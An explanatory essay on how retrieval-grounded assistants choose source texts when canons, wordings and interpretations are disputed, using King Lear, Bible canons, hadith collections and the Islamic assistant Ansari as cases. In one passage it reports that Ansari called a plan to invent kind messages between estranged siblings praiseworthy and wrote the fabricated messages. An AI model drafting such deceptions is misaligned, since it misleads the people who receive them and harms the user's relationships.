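# Choosing source texts for retrieval-grounded assistants when the sources are contested

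## How a retrieval-grounded assistant uses its sources

A retrieval-grounded AI assistant answers from passages it fetches from a chosen collection of texts, called its corpus, rather than from memory alone. It usually cites those passages. Engineers mostly call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They use it because a language model working from memory can invent facts and sources, and is limited to what its training data contained. Public information services, law firms and religious organisations now run such assistants.

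For many subjects, choosing a corpus is a practical matter. A company's manual, for example, has one current version, and the assistant should have it. The choice is harder for scriptures, classics, treaties and old laws, because communities disagree about which books belong, surviving copies differ in wording, and translators settle points that readers of the original still argue about. Someone has to choose which texts the assistant will search, and most users never learn which ones that person chose.

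### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a student asks an assistant whose corpus holds Shakespeare's plays how Cordelia, in *King Lear*, expects her marriage to differ from her sisters'.

Before a question arrives, software has already split the plays into passages, the units it will store, fetch and cite. A passage might be a line, a speech, a scene or a fixed number of words. Cordelia ends a speech with "Sure I shall never marry like my sisters", just after telling her father that a husband will take half her love with him. If the software splits the speech between those two sentences, it separates the line from most of its explanation. Longer passages keep the context, but they match questions less precisely and make citations less specific. Splitting can also remove the speaker's name, the scene and the edition, unless someone attached them to each passage beforehand.

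Next the software makes the passages searchable. A keyword index lists which words occur in which passages, and the usual scoring rule, BM25, scores a passage by adding up a weight for each word it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and longer passages score lower for the same matches. Vector search matches passages to the question by meaning. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each passage and the question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. A common score for a passage *p* against a question *q* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way.

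Keyword search misses passages whose words differ from the question's. A search for "every" will miss the old spelling "euery" unless someone has modernised the text or set up the index to treat the two as one word. Vector search handles such variation better but is worse at distinguishing texts with small differences. Changing one word hardly moves a vector, so two printings of the same speech have almost identical vectors. *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) tested Arabic language models on questions about the Qur'an and hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did), giving them material retrieved from a historical dictionary. Keyword search and a hybrid search did about equally well overall, but the model got 10 questions right only with keyword search and 10 others right only with the hybrid. That is only 20 questions, but the overall scores alone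 would not show the difference.

When the student asks a question, the software retrieves the few closest passages, often five or ten, and leaves out everything else, even passages ranked just below the cut-off. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this sort, an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union from about 670 vetted articles. The service uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds close vectors quickly but sometimes misses one. If a corpus holds two printings of *King Lear*, near-identical speeches can take up places that other passages could fill, but an engineer who deletes duplicates to make room may delete the one with the words that answer the question.

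Retrieving more text only partly solves the problem. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a paper on machine translation of medieval Latin manuscripts, collects earlier findings that models overlook relevant details in long, crowded inputs and can be distracted by loosely related material. A model given too much source material sometimes copies words from it instead of translating. Some of this evidence comes from 2024 models, but work from 2026 still reports the problem.

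Last, the model receives the question and the fetched passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and writes the answer. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and point out that standard RAG has no citation mechanism, so designers have to add one. Of the studies reviewed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences, so readers often have to search the cited text for the relevant words. The model may also omit a source's doubts when it condenses the text, and a citation that supports the answer does not prove that the model relied on it.

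This order, fetching before writing, is the most common in the survey, used in 58% of the approaches that bring in outside evidence. Designs in which the model decides when to search as it writes made up only 4%, but the survey's literature search dates from February 2025 and such designs have spread since. Repeated searching can recover a passage that the first attempt missed, but only if the passage is in the corpus.

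If all goes well, the assistant replies that Cordelia will not keep all her love for her father once she marries, though her sisters claim to have done so, and cites Act 1, scene 1. This is a good answer, but whether the assistant can support it with Cordelia's own words depends on which version of *King Lear* it has.

### Work, text and document

The play survives in two early versions, a small-format Quarto of 1608 and the First Folio, the collected plays of 1623. In *An Introduction to This Text*, the preface to their edition, Mowat and Werstine count over 100 lines found only in the Folio and about 300 found only in the Quarto, including a whole scene. The two versions also differ in over 800 individual words. In the Folio, Cordelia's speech stops at "sisters". Only the Quarto continues with the half-line "To love my father all", which states the difference the student asked about.

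An assistant that has only the Folio can therefore do one of three things. It can infer the answer from what Cordelia has just told her father about a husband, or it can decline to answer. Or it can supply the missing half-line from memory, since the play very likely appeared many times in the model's training data, and wrongly cite the Folio for it.

Textual scholars distinguish three things that people commonly call "*King Lear*". A document is the object that carries the marks, such as one library's copy of the Quarto. A text is the wording that a reader makes out from those marks. The work is what all the texts are texts of. Robinson (2013), in *text*, a definition for a lexicon of scholarly editing, describes the text as the link between document and work, and holds that the work never has a fixed physical form. The distinction between text and document matters for the Quarto because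 its printers corrected pages while the press was running, so surviving copies of the same printing have different readings. Scholars have therefore put together "the Quarto text" from several documents.

A file in a corpus is also a document, usually a late one. Somebody typed or scanned it from an edition, which an editor had made from earlier documents. A reference such as "Act 1, scene 1" identifies a place in the work but not a version of the text, so two assistants can quote different words for the same reference and both be correct.

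A witness is a manuscript, printing or early quotation that preserves some form of a text and so is evidence for it. Studia Stemmatologica's *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum* (2015), a reference work on how texts descend from copy to copy, distinguishes direct witnesses, which contain the text itself, from indirect ones such as a paraphrase or a translation. A variant is a place where witnesses or editions differ in wording. For example, early in the Quarto of *King Lear*, the Earl of Gloucester mentions the king's planned "division of the kingdoms", but the Folio has "kingdom", so an editor has to choose between them.

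An edition is a text that someone has prepared for readers. In a critical edition, the editor compares the witnesses, settles on a text and reports the evidence in a critical apparatus, the notes that record variants and the reasons for the printed reading. Mowat and Werstine's edition shows how many decisions this takes. They start from the Folio, add words from the Quarto where the Folio seems to have a gap, and mark the additions with pointed brackets, which conversion to plain text can easily strip out. They chose the Folio because it needed fewer repairs, and they think it is impossible to establish which of the two is closer to Shakespeare.

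A translation is a text of the work in another language. A canon is the set of works that a community accepts as authoritative, so the definition depends heavily on what "authoritative" means. Shillingsburg (2013), in *work*, another entry in the editing lexicon, defines a work in two ways. It can be the category of all texts that appear to be versions of the same artistic unit, however inaccurate, or it can be whatever the authoritative texts imply. Shillingsburg leaves open what makes a text authoritative and adds that each editor or archivist has to spell it out. Anyone who assembles a corpus has answered that question in some way, often without writing the answer down.

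### What grounding does to trust

Grounding is attractive because it limits what the model may assert to what the corpus contains. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) write of an Islamic assistant that "the corpus is the boundary of assertion". This boundary is partly an instruction, and it holds only as far as the model follows it. Even if it holds perfectly, users have to wonder who chose the corpus, and with whose texts in mind, instead of whether the model remembers correctly. Einarsson and colleagues write that grounding "moves the problem rather than removing it", since a system with flawless citations still needs sources that deserve trust.

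When texts are contested, choosing sources that are good by ordinary standards is not enough either. For example, churches disagree about whether the Bible supports praying for the dead. Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include 2 Maccabees, which describes and praises such prayer in chapter 12, but Protestant Bibles leave the book out of the canon. An assistant with a Catholic corpus will cite the chapter, while one with a Protestant corpus will report that it found no clear support. Both answers represent their sources accurately, so a checker who compared them with their citations would pass both. Yet each answer takes one side of an old dispute between churches, and the user may not know that the dispute exists.

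This makes the choice of corpus a question of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in keeping with the intentions and values of the people they serve. Here those people disagree with each other, but a single decision determines which sources the assistant uses for all of them.

Publishers have always chosen texts for their readers. Every printed Bible has a canon, and every school edition of *Lear* has an editor. No corpus is neutral, so it makes little sense to complain that somebody chose. But readers can see less of the choice when they use an assistant. A printed edition has a title page, usually a preface, and rival editions on the same shelf, and a search engine at least gives a ranked list of links to inspect, while an assistant returns one composed answer. Einarsson and colleagues also warn against solving this by having the provider vet every source, because vetting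 can become editorial control and people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy.

Editors have long faced a version of this difficulty. Van Mierlo (2025), in *Scholarly Editing in Perspective*, argues that editing a text intervenes in its meaning, although the editor's role is usually invisible. Van Mierlo bases the editor's authority on three obligations: to respect the textual evidence, to record and account for every intervention, and to apply a justifiable rationale consistently. A retrieval pipeline does not require the corpus owner to meet any of these obligations.

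Searching the open web still favors some sources over others. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that AI answers about Islam repeatedly relied on a few heavily indexed websites rather than drawing evenly on the breadth of Islamic scholarship, with Quran.com, Tanzil and Altafsir apparently dominant for Qur'anic content. These sites resemble what textual scholars call a vulgate, which Studia Stemmatologica defines as the form of a text that spread most widely, often a blend of several witnesses, and which can drive other forms out of existence. A web search is very likely to find a widely circulated wording, but wide circulation is only weak evidence that the wording is old or correct.

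### Three kinds of dispute

Disputes over a source text may be about which works count, which wording is right, or what the wording means. A retrieval system handles each kind of dispute differently, so a fix for one can be useless for another.

Disputes over which works belong in a collection are the hardest to notice from within the retrieval system. The First Folio left out *Pericles* and *The Two Noble Kinsmen*, which most collected editions of Shakespeare now include. If an assistant has only the Folio plays, a question about *Pericles* will still return the closest passages from other plays unless a designer has set a minimum score for matches. Better ranking cannot fix this, so someone has to add the missing works or tell users which canon the assistant uses.

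When the wording of a source is disputed, the corpus may contain both readings. A speech in *King Lear* attacks flatterers who, in the Quarto, "Reneag, affirme" (deny and agree) as their masters' moods shift. The Folio has "Revenge, affirme". Van Mierlo treats the choice as a matter of weighing the two senses in context. An assistant that retrieves only one printing adopts its reading by accident, and its answer won't show that another exists. In such cases, the useful work is selecting editions and storing variants where a search can find them.

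Readers can agree on the words of a text and still disagree about what they mean. In the last scene of *King Lear*, Lear says "my poor fool is hanged". Both printings have the phrase, but readers differ over whether he means his jester or Cordelia, since "fool" could also be a term of affection. Retrieving more printings would not settle the question, so the assistant needs commentary from more than one side, and its answer has to attribute each reading to its source.

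The categories sometimes overlap. Mowat and Werstine report that some editors consider the Quarto and the Folio two independent Shakespearean versions that should not be combined. On that view, hundreds of disputes about wording become something closer to a dispute about which works there are. Translation also mixes questions of wording with questions of meaning. A translator of "my poor fool" may have to choose between a word for a jester and a word for a loved child, and a corpus that holds only the translation then loses the ambiguity of the English.

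## Deciding whose canon the assistant answers from

Two assistants with the same language model, retrieval software and instructions can disagree about what the Bible says on praying for the dead if one retrieves from a Catholic Bible and the other from a Protestant one.

The best match in the Catholic corpus will almost certainly be 2 Maccabees 12:38–45. Judas Maccabeus, a Jewish commander of the second century BC, goes back to bury soldiers who died in battle and finds pagan charms under their tunics. His men pray for God to blot out the sin, and he sends silver to Jerusalem to pay for a sacrifice. The narrator approves, saying that praying for the dead would have been foolish if Judas had not expected them to rise again.

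A search of the Protestant corpus still returns passages, but they are less relevant. They might include Paul's puzzling remark about people being baptised for the dead (1 Corinthians 15:29) or King David ending his fast after his child dies (2 Samuel 12). An unreliable model will present a doctrine based on these passages instead of treating them as only loosely related to the question.

Arguments about the canon have historically been tied to arguments about doctrine, so a designer cannot simply settle the canon on neutral grounds and let the doctrine follow. In 1519 the Catholic theologian Johann Eck cited this chapter against Martin Luther in a debate about purgatory, and Luther answered that the book was not in the canon and so could not settle the matter. The Church of England later took a middle course in its Thirty-Nine Articles, which allow the church to read books like 2 Maccabees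 for examples of good conduct but not to base doctrine on them. An ordinary index can only include or exclude a passage, so the designer would have to label the passage and instruct the model to respect the label.

A community's practice doesn't always follow from its canon either. The Jewish Bible also lacks 2 Maccabees, yet Jews say memorial prayers for the dead, and the early Lutheran confessions do not forbid such prayer. An assistant needs sources beyond a Bible to tell people what their own community does.

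Hadith raise a harder version of the problem. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026), a test of Islamic knowledge for language models, lists the six collections that Sunni Muslims widely accept as the most reliable: Bukhari, Muslim, Abu Dawud, Tirmidhi, Nasa'i and Ibn Majah. Twelver Shia, the largest Shia branch, rely mainly on four other books, the best known being al-Kulayni's *al-Kafi*. These books also preserve many sayings of the imams, the leaders whom Shia regard as the Prophet's rightful successors, so the word "hadith" covers different material in the two traditions. A user might ask about temporary marriage, a contract with a fixed end date. Sunni collections contain reports that the Prophet finally forbade it, while Shia collections contain reports that it remains lawful. An honest assistant whose corpus lacks 2 Maccabees can at least report that it found nothing, but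 here either corpus yields a full, well-cited answer with no sign that the other corpus exists.

### Pluralism in the model and in the corpus

Developers need a policy on whose canon the assistant answers from. The assistant can use one tradition's canon and say so, let the user choose, present several traditions side by side, or follow academic historians.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, answers a question with the whole set of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if it has some evidence behind it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a specified attribute,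 such as "Catholic". A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts newer alignment methods by the same three types.

Setting traditions side by side is an attempt at Overton pluralism, and letting the user choose one is an attempt at steerable pluralism. An assistant fixed to one tradition isn't pluralistic under any of these definitions, though a society with many such assistants, each fixed to a different tradition, might be.

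Distributional pluralism is a poor policy for answering questions. If six in ten people in the reference population were Catholic, six in ten users would hear about Judas Maccabeus and the rest would not, whatever their own religion. Sorensen and colleagues consider it mainly useful for simulating or surveying populations. But a designer can produce something like it by accident. If every tradition's texts go into a single index, most of the retrieved passages will tend to come from the tradition with the most digitised text. The answers then depend on the amount of text, which may have little to do with the number of believers.

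The definitions describe models, but a retrieval-grounded assistant also needs suitable texts to search. If a perfectly steerable model is told to answer as a Shia scholar but can search only Sunni hadith, it has to decline or rely on what it learned in training.

### One declared tradition

One argument for serving a single tradition is that most believers read scripture alongside law, commentary and custom. A corpus for one community can cover all of these in some depth, and the community's own scholars can check the answers. A user who asks whether an injection breaks the fast then gets a usable answer instead of a summary of what different religions teach.

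The worry is that users will give a model's interpretation of a sacred text the authority of the text itself. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* describes cases in which Gita GPT, a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita, condoned killing in defence of one's *dharma*, or duty, and cited passages in support. Defenders can answer that a tradition includes more than its scripture, and that centuries of Hindu commentary would have given the chatbot alternatives to a literal reading.

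A richer corpus can bring its own mistakes. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests how eight AI systems counsel Muslims. In one scenario, a user wants to reconcile estranged siblings by passing each of them kind words that the other never said. Ansari, the Islamic assistant, retrieved a genuine concession that permits a benevolent untruth to make peace. It told the user that the plan was highly praised and wrote the fabricated messages. The same base model without retrieval, working from a one-page guide that included a rule against inventing quotations, refused and suggested truthful wording. Ansari's source was authentic and came from the right tradition, but Kadous and Olsen judge that it did not fit the case.

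### Letting the user choose

A user who says "I'm Catholic" has told the assistant which canon to use, so nobody has to decide whose canon is correct, which is the designer's hardest question. The same assistant can serve a Catholic and a Baptist equally well if it holds both sets of texts and searches the right one.

Models change their answers when told the user's faith. Kadous and Olsen wrote 140 everyday dilemmas, such as a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, and after each first answer pushed the model to drop or soften its advice. Two AI judges scored the replies from −1 (harmful company for a Muslim) to +1, using texts from a classical compilation on virtue. When the researchers added that the user was a practising Muslim, GPT-5.5's score rose from +0.28 to +0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from +0.23 to +0.65. All seven general-purpose models gained at least 0.34. On dilemmas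 with no religious content, these models cited scripture in 0–4% of first answers when the user's faith was not stated and in 64–98% when it was.

A single sentence changes the counsel a great deal, but whether it improves the counsel is less certain, because the two judges gave exactly the same grade only 66% of the time and Islamic scholars have not yet reviewed the scenarios. The experiment also steers models towards Islam as a whole, without testing whether they can tell a Sunni answer from a Shia one, or distinguish between the Hanafi and Maliki schools, two of the four main Sunni schools of law. "Muslim" is a very broad attribute, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can obscure differences among the people they are meant to represent.

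Religious critics complain instead that if changing tradition takes one click, users can go through the menu until they find the ruling they wanted. MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), a favourable account of Ansari, tells readers never to use AI to find "loopholes". The opposite danger is that the assistant only tells people what their own side thinks. People could always look for a more lenient cleric or avoid everyone who disagreed with them, but software makes both easier. A designer can reduce the first problem by keeping the chosen tradition fixed throughout a conversation, and the second by briefly noting where other traditions differ.

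Letting users choose a tradition doesn't remove the need for a default. Some users don't know which tradition they belong to, some are curious outsiders, and some never open the settings, but the assistant still has to answer them. Someone also has to write the list of options, and offering "Christian" and "Muslim" as single choices treats the disputes within each as minor.

### Several traditions side by side

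Presenting several traditions with attribution is the natural policy for a public library or a school, where no single tradition has authority over the users. It is also the only policy under which users will reliably learn of a dispute they didn't know about. If asked about praying for the dead, the assistant would cite 2 Maccabees, say which churches accept the book as scripture, and cite Protestant sources that reject or permit the practice.

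One ranked search for the closest passages may return ten from the same tradition, so the designer needs to search each tradition separately and reserve places for each in the results. Training can help the model present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier approach that combined a general model with several community-specific ones and used another model to merge their outputs. It then trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. Such a model still needs texts to attribute the perspectives to, or it will be describing other people's beliefs from memory.

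One objection to this policy is that it creates false balance. If every view gets a paragraph, a fringe reading looks as respectable as the settled teaching of a large church. The answers are also too long, and a believer who asks a practical question may hear a list of options as a polite way of saying that none of them is true. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they add that models were bad at expressing this in 2024.

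The task is easier for an assistant with sources than for a model working alone. "The Catholic Church teaches this, and here is the passage in its catechism" can be checked, and it doesn't imply that the teaching is right or that all teachings are equally good. Deciding which traditions to include is harder. Requiring a minimum number of adherents would exclude small communities with long written traditions, and requiring scholarly respect would leave the decision to scholars.

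### Historical scholarship

Some designers would prefer to leave the choice to academic historians of religion, who publish their evidence. Anyone who can read an argument about a manuscript's date can assess it, whatever they believe. Historians' methods can also correct a tradition's account of itself. A teacher who commented on the MuslimMatters article had asked Ansari about a hadith, found in the most respected Sunni collections, in which God creates Adam sixty cubits (about 90 feet) tall. According to the teacher, Ansari's answer ruled out Muslims rejecting the hadith and suggested that gravity might have been different on the early earth. The teacher wrote that ChatGPT's answer would at least include the possibility that the story came from older Israelite lore. This is one user's account, but it shows that a corpus drawn entirely from within a tradition can lack historical explanations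 of that tradition's stories.

Believers have good reason to deny that historians are neutral judges. Historians normally exclude miracles as explanations, so they turn "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" into a question about what early Christians believed and when they began to believe it. A Christian may find that interesting and still feel that the assistant has answered a different question.

Besides reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues define correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or would win agreement from the overwhelming majority of people of all backgrounds. "Which Bibles contain 2 Maccabees?" has a correct answer, while "Should I pray for my mother, who died last year?" has only reasonable ones. Historical scholarship is very good at answering the first kind of question, and an assistant should use it there under any policy. But when a user asks the second kind, the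 assistant should not substitute a question of the first kind and answer that instead.

### Is there a neutral default?

A designer might avoid the choice by leaving religion out unless the user brings it up. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) has tested what models do when given no information about the user. Its members come from Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish), according to Deseret News, a newspaper owned by the Latter-day Saint church. The consortium has an interest in showing that AI neglects religion, but it has published its methods in enough detail for readers to see where the findings are weak.

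Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion, on topics such as grief, marriage, honesty and purpose. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave full credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader even once. The models averaged 0.084 out of 1. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans to each rate ten questions on whether they would expect a religious reference in the answer. They call the gap between these expectations and the models' answers "omissive bias" and publish the questions as the AllFaith benchmark.

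Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 of their 343 questions on which people and models differed most, so the benchmark can't show how large that gap is across ordinary questions. In the full set, the average human rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, or "maybe". The survey described a conversation "between two ordinary people", so it didn't measure what anyone wants from an AI system. The judge also gave no credit to an answer that advised talking to a "spiritual advisor", although that looks like a mention of a religious leader.

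The paper also contradicts itself about where the omission is worst. Its abstract and discussion say that models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death or meaning than on practical ones about grief, but its results section reports higher scores for grief than for meaning and purpose. The results section fits better with the figure in Deseret News, which is 3% for existential and metaphysical questions, against 53% of people who expected some religious or ethical content.

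Even so, a rate near 8% on questions about forgiveness and death is low and hard to call neutral. A model that suggests a therapist and a friend but never a priest favors some sources of help over others. The study can't establish the right rate. Its comparison with public expectations is a distributional standard, with Americans as the population, and more religious participants expected more religion. People expected a religious element in the answer to "How old is the universe?", but many users, including religious ones, would want a model to say 13.8 billion years and leave religion out.

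In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who has belonged to one religion for life, feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. They tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, on 20 models, for 3,640 responses. GPT 5.4 scored each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Every model showed some asymmetry between joining and leaving, measured as the average of |J_r − L_r| over the 14 identities, where J_r is the model's average score for joining religion *r* and L_r is its average for leaving it.

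On average, models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. But for nine of the 14 identities, the models did not reach 75% agreement on the direction of the preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, and GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it.

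Deseret News reported these results as bias, but Israelsen and colleagues do not judge whether the asymmetries are unfair. They all work at Brigham Young University or the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the omission study. Some of the asymmetries may reflect facts about the religions. A warning that former Jehovah's Witnesses often say they lost a great deal by leaving is relevant to someone thinking of joining, and a model that left it out for the sake of symmetry would serve that person worse.

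Both studies tested models without a corpus, so they don't directly measure a grounded assistant. They do show what models default to when the corpus and the instructions leave a choice open. These defaults vary from model to model, so an operator who replaces the base model may change the assistant's religious leanings even if the sources stay the same. Models also favor some retrieved sources over others, a separate problem that a later section covers.

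### Answering from within the tradition asked about

The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches and writers, recommends in its *AI Christian Benchmark* that an assistant answer each religious question by default from the consensus of the tradition it concerns. The assistant would then say which tradition it had assumed and ask whether the user wanted another.

The proposal comes with a test in which seven scholars graded seven AI platforms on seven common search questions, including "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Is the Bible reliable?". Graham's executive summary in *AI Christian Benchmark* gives DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity 64 points out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61, GPT 4o 59, Grok 4 52, Claude 4 Sonnet 50 and Llama 3.7 40. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the marking scale is now more interesting than the ranking. No platform reached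 65 overall, the score that broadly means agreement with the Nicene Creed, which Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches share. A score of 80 means agreement with The Gospel Coalition's own Foundation Documents and historic Protestant creeds.

On that scale, a Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" could match the teaching of the largest Christian church and still score below 80. The sponsor is entitled to measure agreement with its own theology, and it publishes the scale. But the proposal recommends fidelity to the consensus of a tradition's adherents, which the scale doesn't measure.

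The proposal gives believers a straight answer, and its closing question shows the user what the assistant assumed, which few current systems do. The Gospel Coalition says that every platform can give a perfect answer once the prompt names a creed, so the change would need no new technology.

The rule of answering from the canon of the tradition asked about is hard to apply when someone asks what the Bible says about praying for the dead. The question is about Christianity, but Christians disagree on the matter, so the assistant has to pick a narrower tradition with no indication of which one the user means. "Does God exist?" is harder still, because it doesn't belong to any one religion and the user may be an atheist. In such cases, the rule leaves the choice of canon to whoever sorts questions into traditions.

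No default is neutral, but some are easier to defend than others. For a general audience, a good answer to the opening question could say that Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include a passage commending prayer for the dead, that Protestant Bibles leave out the book containing it, and that most Protestant churches do not teach the practice. It would then ask which tradition the user has in mind. This combines attribution with user choice in three sentences. It also requires the operator to put both canons in the corpus, and a well-meant policy is most likely to fail at that step.

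### Ansari's written policy

Ansari is an example of an assistant with such a policy in writing. It has run since June 2023 and, Kadous and colleagues report, had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages by March 2026. The team added retrieval around October 2024, so not all of those conversations used it.

The model can search four corpora: the Qur'an in Arabic and translation, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of *tafsir*, or commentary on the Qur'an. It decides whether to search and can run up to ten searches per question. In a sample of 22,081 conversations, it searched the Qur'an in 51.6%, hadith in 43.8%, the legal encyclopedia in 34.1% and the commentary in 3.2%. The corpora include the interpretive works that distinguish a tradition from scripture alone, but the model rarely searches the one devoted to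 the Qur'an.

Outside search services supply the texts, so other organisations have made some of the choices. The paper doesn't name the hadith collections, and their names would be the most important detail for a Shia reader.

The policy is in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It defines Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition. It requires the model to cite the Qur'an, hadith and the legal encyclopedia only from search results, to give a specific reference for any statement it attributes to a scholar, and to base any answer about what is obligatory or forbidden on direct evidence. Where scholars disagree, Ansari must present the main positions objectively and put consensus first. It may not promote a minority opinion as mainstream or declare one legitimate position definitively correct.

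This makes Ansari a hybrid. It aims at something like Overton pluralism among the Sunni schools, but stays within that one declared tradition. The rule protects only positions that Sunni scholars already accept as "legitimate", which presumably excludes a Shia ruling on temporary marriage. This limit is reasonable for an assistant that calls itself Sunni, as long as users know about it.

Kadous and colleagues publish the prompt in the project's repository, which they describe as a matter of accountability. This is more than most operators do, and it lets critics quote the rule they object to. But few people who question Ansari on WhatsApp, one of the platforms it runs on, will read a code repository first. On Ansari's software page, the developers warn that the assistant "is not always correct and can get things wrong". They also list plans for it to remember which scholars a user turns to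 and to let Islamic organisations customise the system. Either change would move Ansari towards user choice.

The policy matters more because of how people use the assistant. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, questions about what to do were about as common as questions about what Islam teaches. A smaller group of users were in distress. Imams and teachers use Ansari heavily to draft sermons and lessons, so its choice of sources affects people who have never used it. MuslimMatters reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar, two leading Sunni institutions, agree that AI cannot replace a human jurist. Kadous and colleagues say the same of Ansari, though they admit that no design can fully stop users from treating a fluent machine as an authority.

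### How well Ansari does

On the *IslamicMMLU* leaderboard in May 2026, Ansari came first with 94.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 93.8%. Ansari scored higher than Gemini on the Qur'an and hadith but lower on law, with 87.2% against 89.1%. The benchmark covers only Sunni sources, so an assistant loses no points for lacking others. Abdelaal and colleagues discourage using its scores to market a system as an authoritative religious adviser.

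Ansari's results were weaker on harder legal questions. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests open-ended reasoning across several schools of law, and its creators ran the test on Ansari themselves. Over 718 questions, Ansari answered 64.5% correctly, against 67.7% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It hallucinated in 21.4% of cases, about as often as GPT-5 (21.3%) and slightly more often than Claude (19.2%). Retrieval had not made Ansari's answers more truthful than those of models working without its corpus. Ansari was much better than GPT-5 at spotting false premises, such as a medieval jurist placed in the twentieth century, and challenged 96.1% of them against GPT-5's 82.4%. Some of these question sets are small, with 15 questions in one and 6 in another.

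During one Ramadan, human raters checked Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations, which Kadous and colleagues consider their most important result. They also say it is no guarantee. If those questions were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 8%, because a system with that rate has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of answering all 34 without a hallucination. Given the 21.4% on harder questions, the safest reading is that Ansari seldom invents things when the question is easy. It also scored 80% and 78% on two exams from an Islamic institute in Chicago, without any course materials.

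*JaleesBench* helps separate the effect of the corpus from that of the instructions, though Ansari's lead author also led that study. When the user's faith was unstated, Ansari scored +0.48 and its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored −0.26. When both systems received the one-page guide to good counsel, the base model scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66. Most of Ansari's advantage as a counsellor apparently came from instructions about whom it was serving and how to speak to them. The corpus helped more on specific points of ritual, where Ansari more often held to the exact ruling when the user pushed back.

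Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school, although it is instructed not to take sides. *IslamicMMLU* tests for such a preference with 800 questions that each offer four correct answers, one from each Sunni school (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali). The questions don't name a school, so a model with no preference should choose each about 25% of the time. A chi-squared test measures the departure from that by adding up (O − E)²/E over the schools, where O is the number of times the model chose a school and E is the 200 expected.

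Abdelaal and colleagues give no figure for the lean, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it. Of the 26 models they first tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a preference that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests, with a chi-squared value of 16.06. But they also report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Over 800 questions, that alone would add about 36 to GPT-5.1's chi-squared value, so its preference should have been significant too. Either the test used fewer answers or one of the figures is wrong.

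If the lean is real, nobody has established its cause. It could come from the legal encyclopedia, the ranking of search results or the base model. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family as Ansari's base model, chose almost evenly among the schools, which hints that the lean comes from the corpus or the prompt, though the two models are not the same. The test also forced a choice between four letters, whereas in conversation Ansari can set out all four positions. A lean could matter in practice to a user who follows the Maliki school, because a ruling from another school may tell them to do something that their own does not require. They would not learn of it from Ansari's published policy, which states that the assistant does not take sides.

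## Choosing between a curated collection and the open web

Ansari can search only the collections that its developers picked. Many other assistants search the open web, where a search engine's ranking determines which pages the model reads.

With a curated collection, the operator can say who vetted each text. But vetting takes time, so the collection has gaps, and it goes out of date unless somebody keeps paying for updates. Web search nearly always finds something on the subject, and it can find pages published that morning. The quality of the results varies, and the operator learns which sources the assistant used only after it has answered.

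A curated collection can go out of date even when its main texts are fixed, as with scripture or an old treaty, because related material changes. A corpus with the Catholic catechism as first published in 1992, for example, would lack the 2018 revision, which calls the death penalty inadmissible.

### Both routes tested in Iceland

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Before the vote, Einarsson and colleagues tested the University of Iceland's question-answering service, Evrópuvefur, with a curated collection and with the open web. The collection was the service's own archive, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous application, and nobody had updated since. In web mode, the model ran its own searches and chose which pages to cite.

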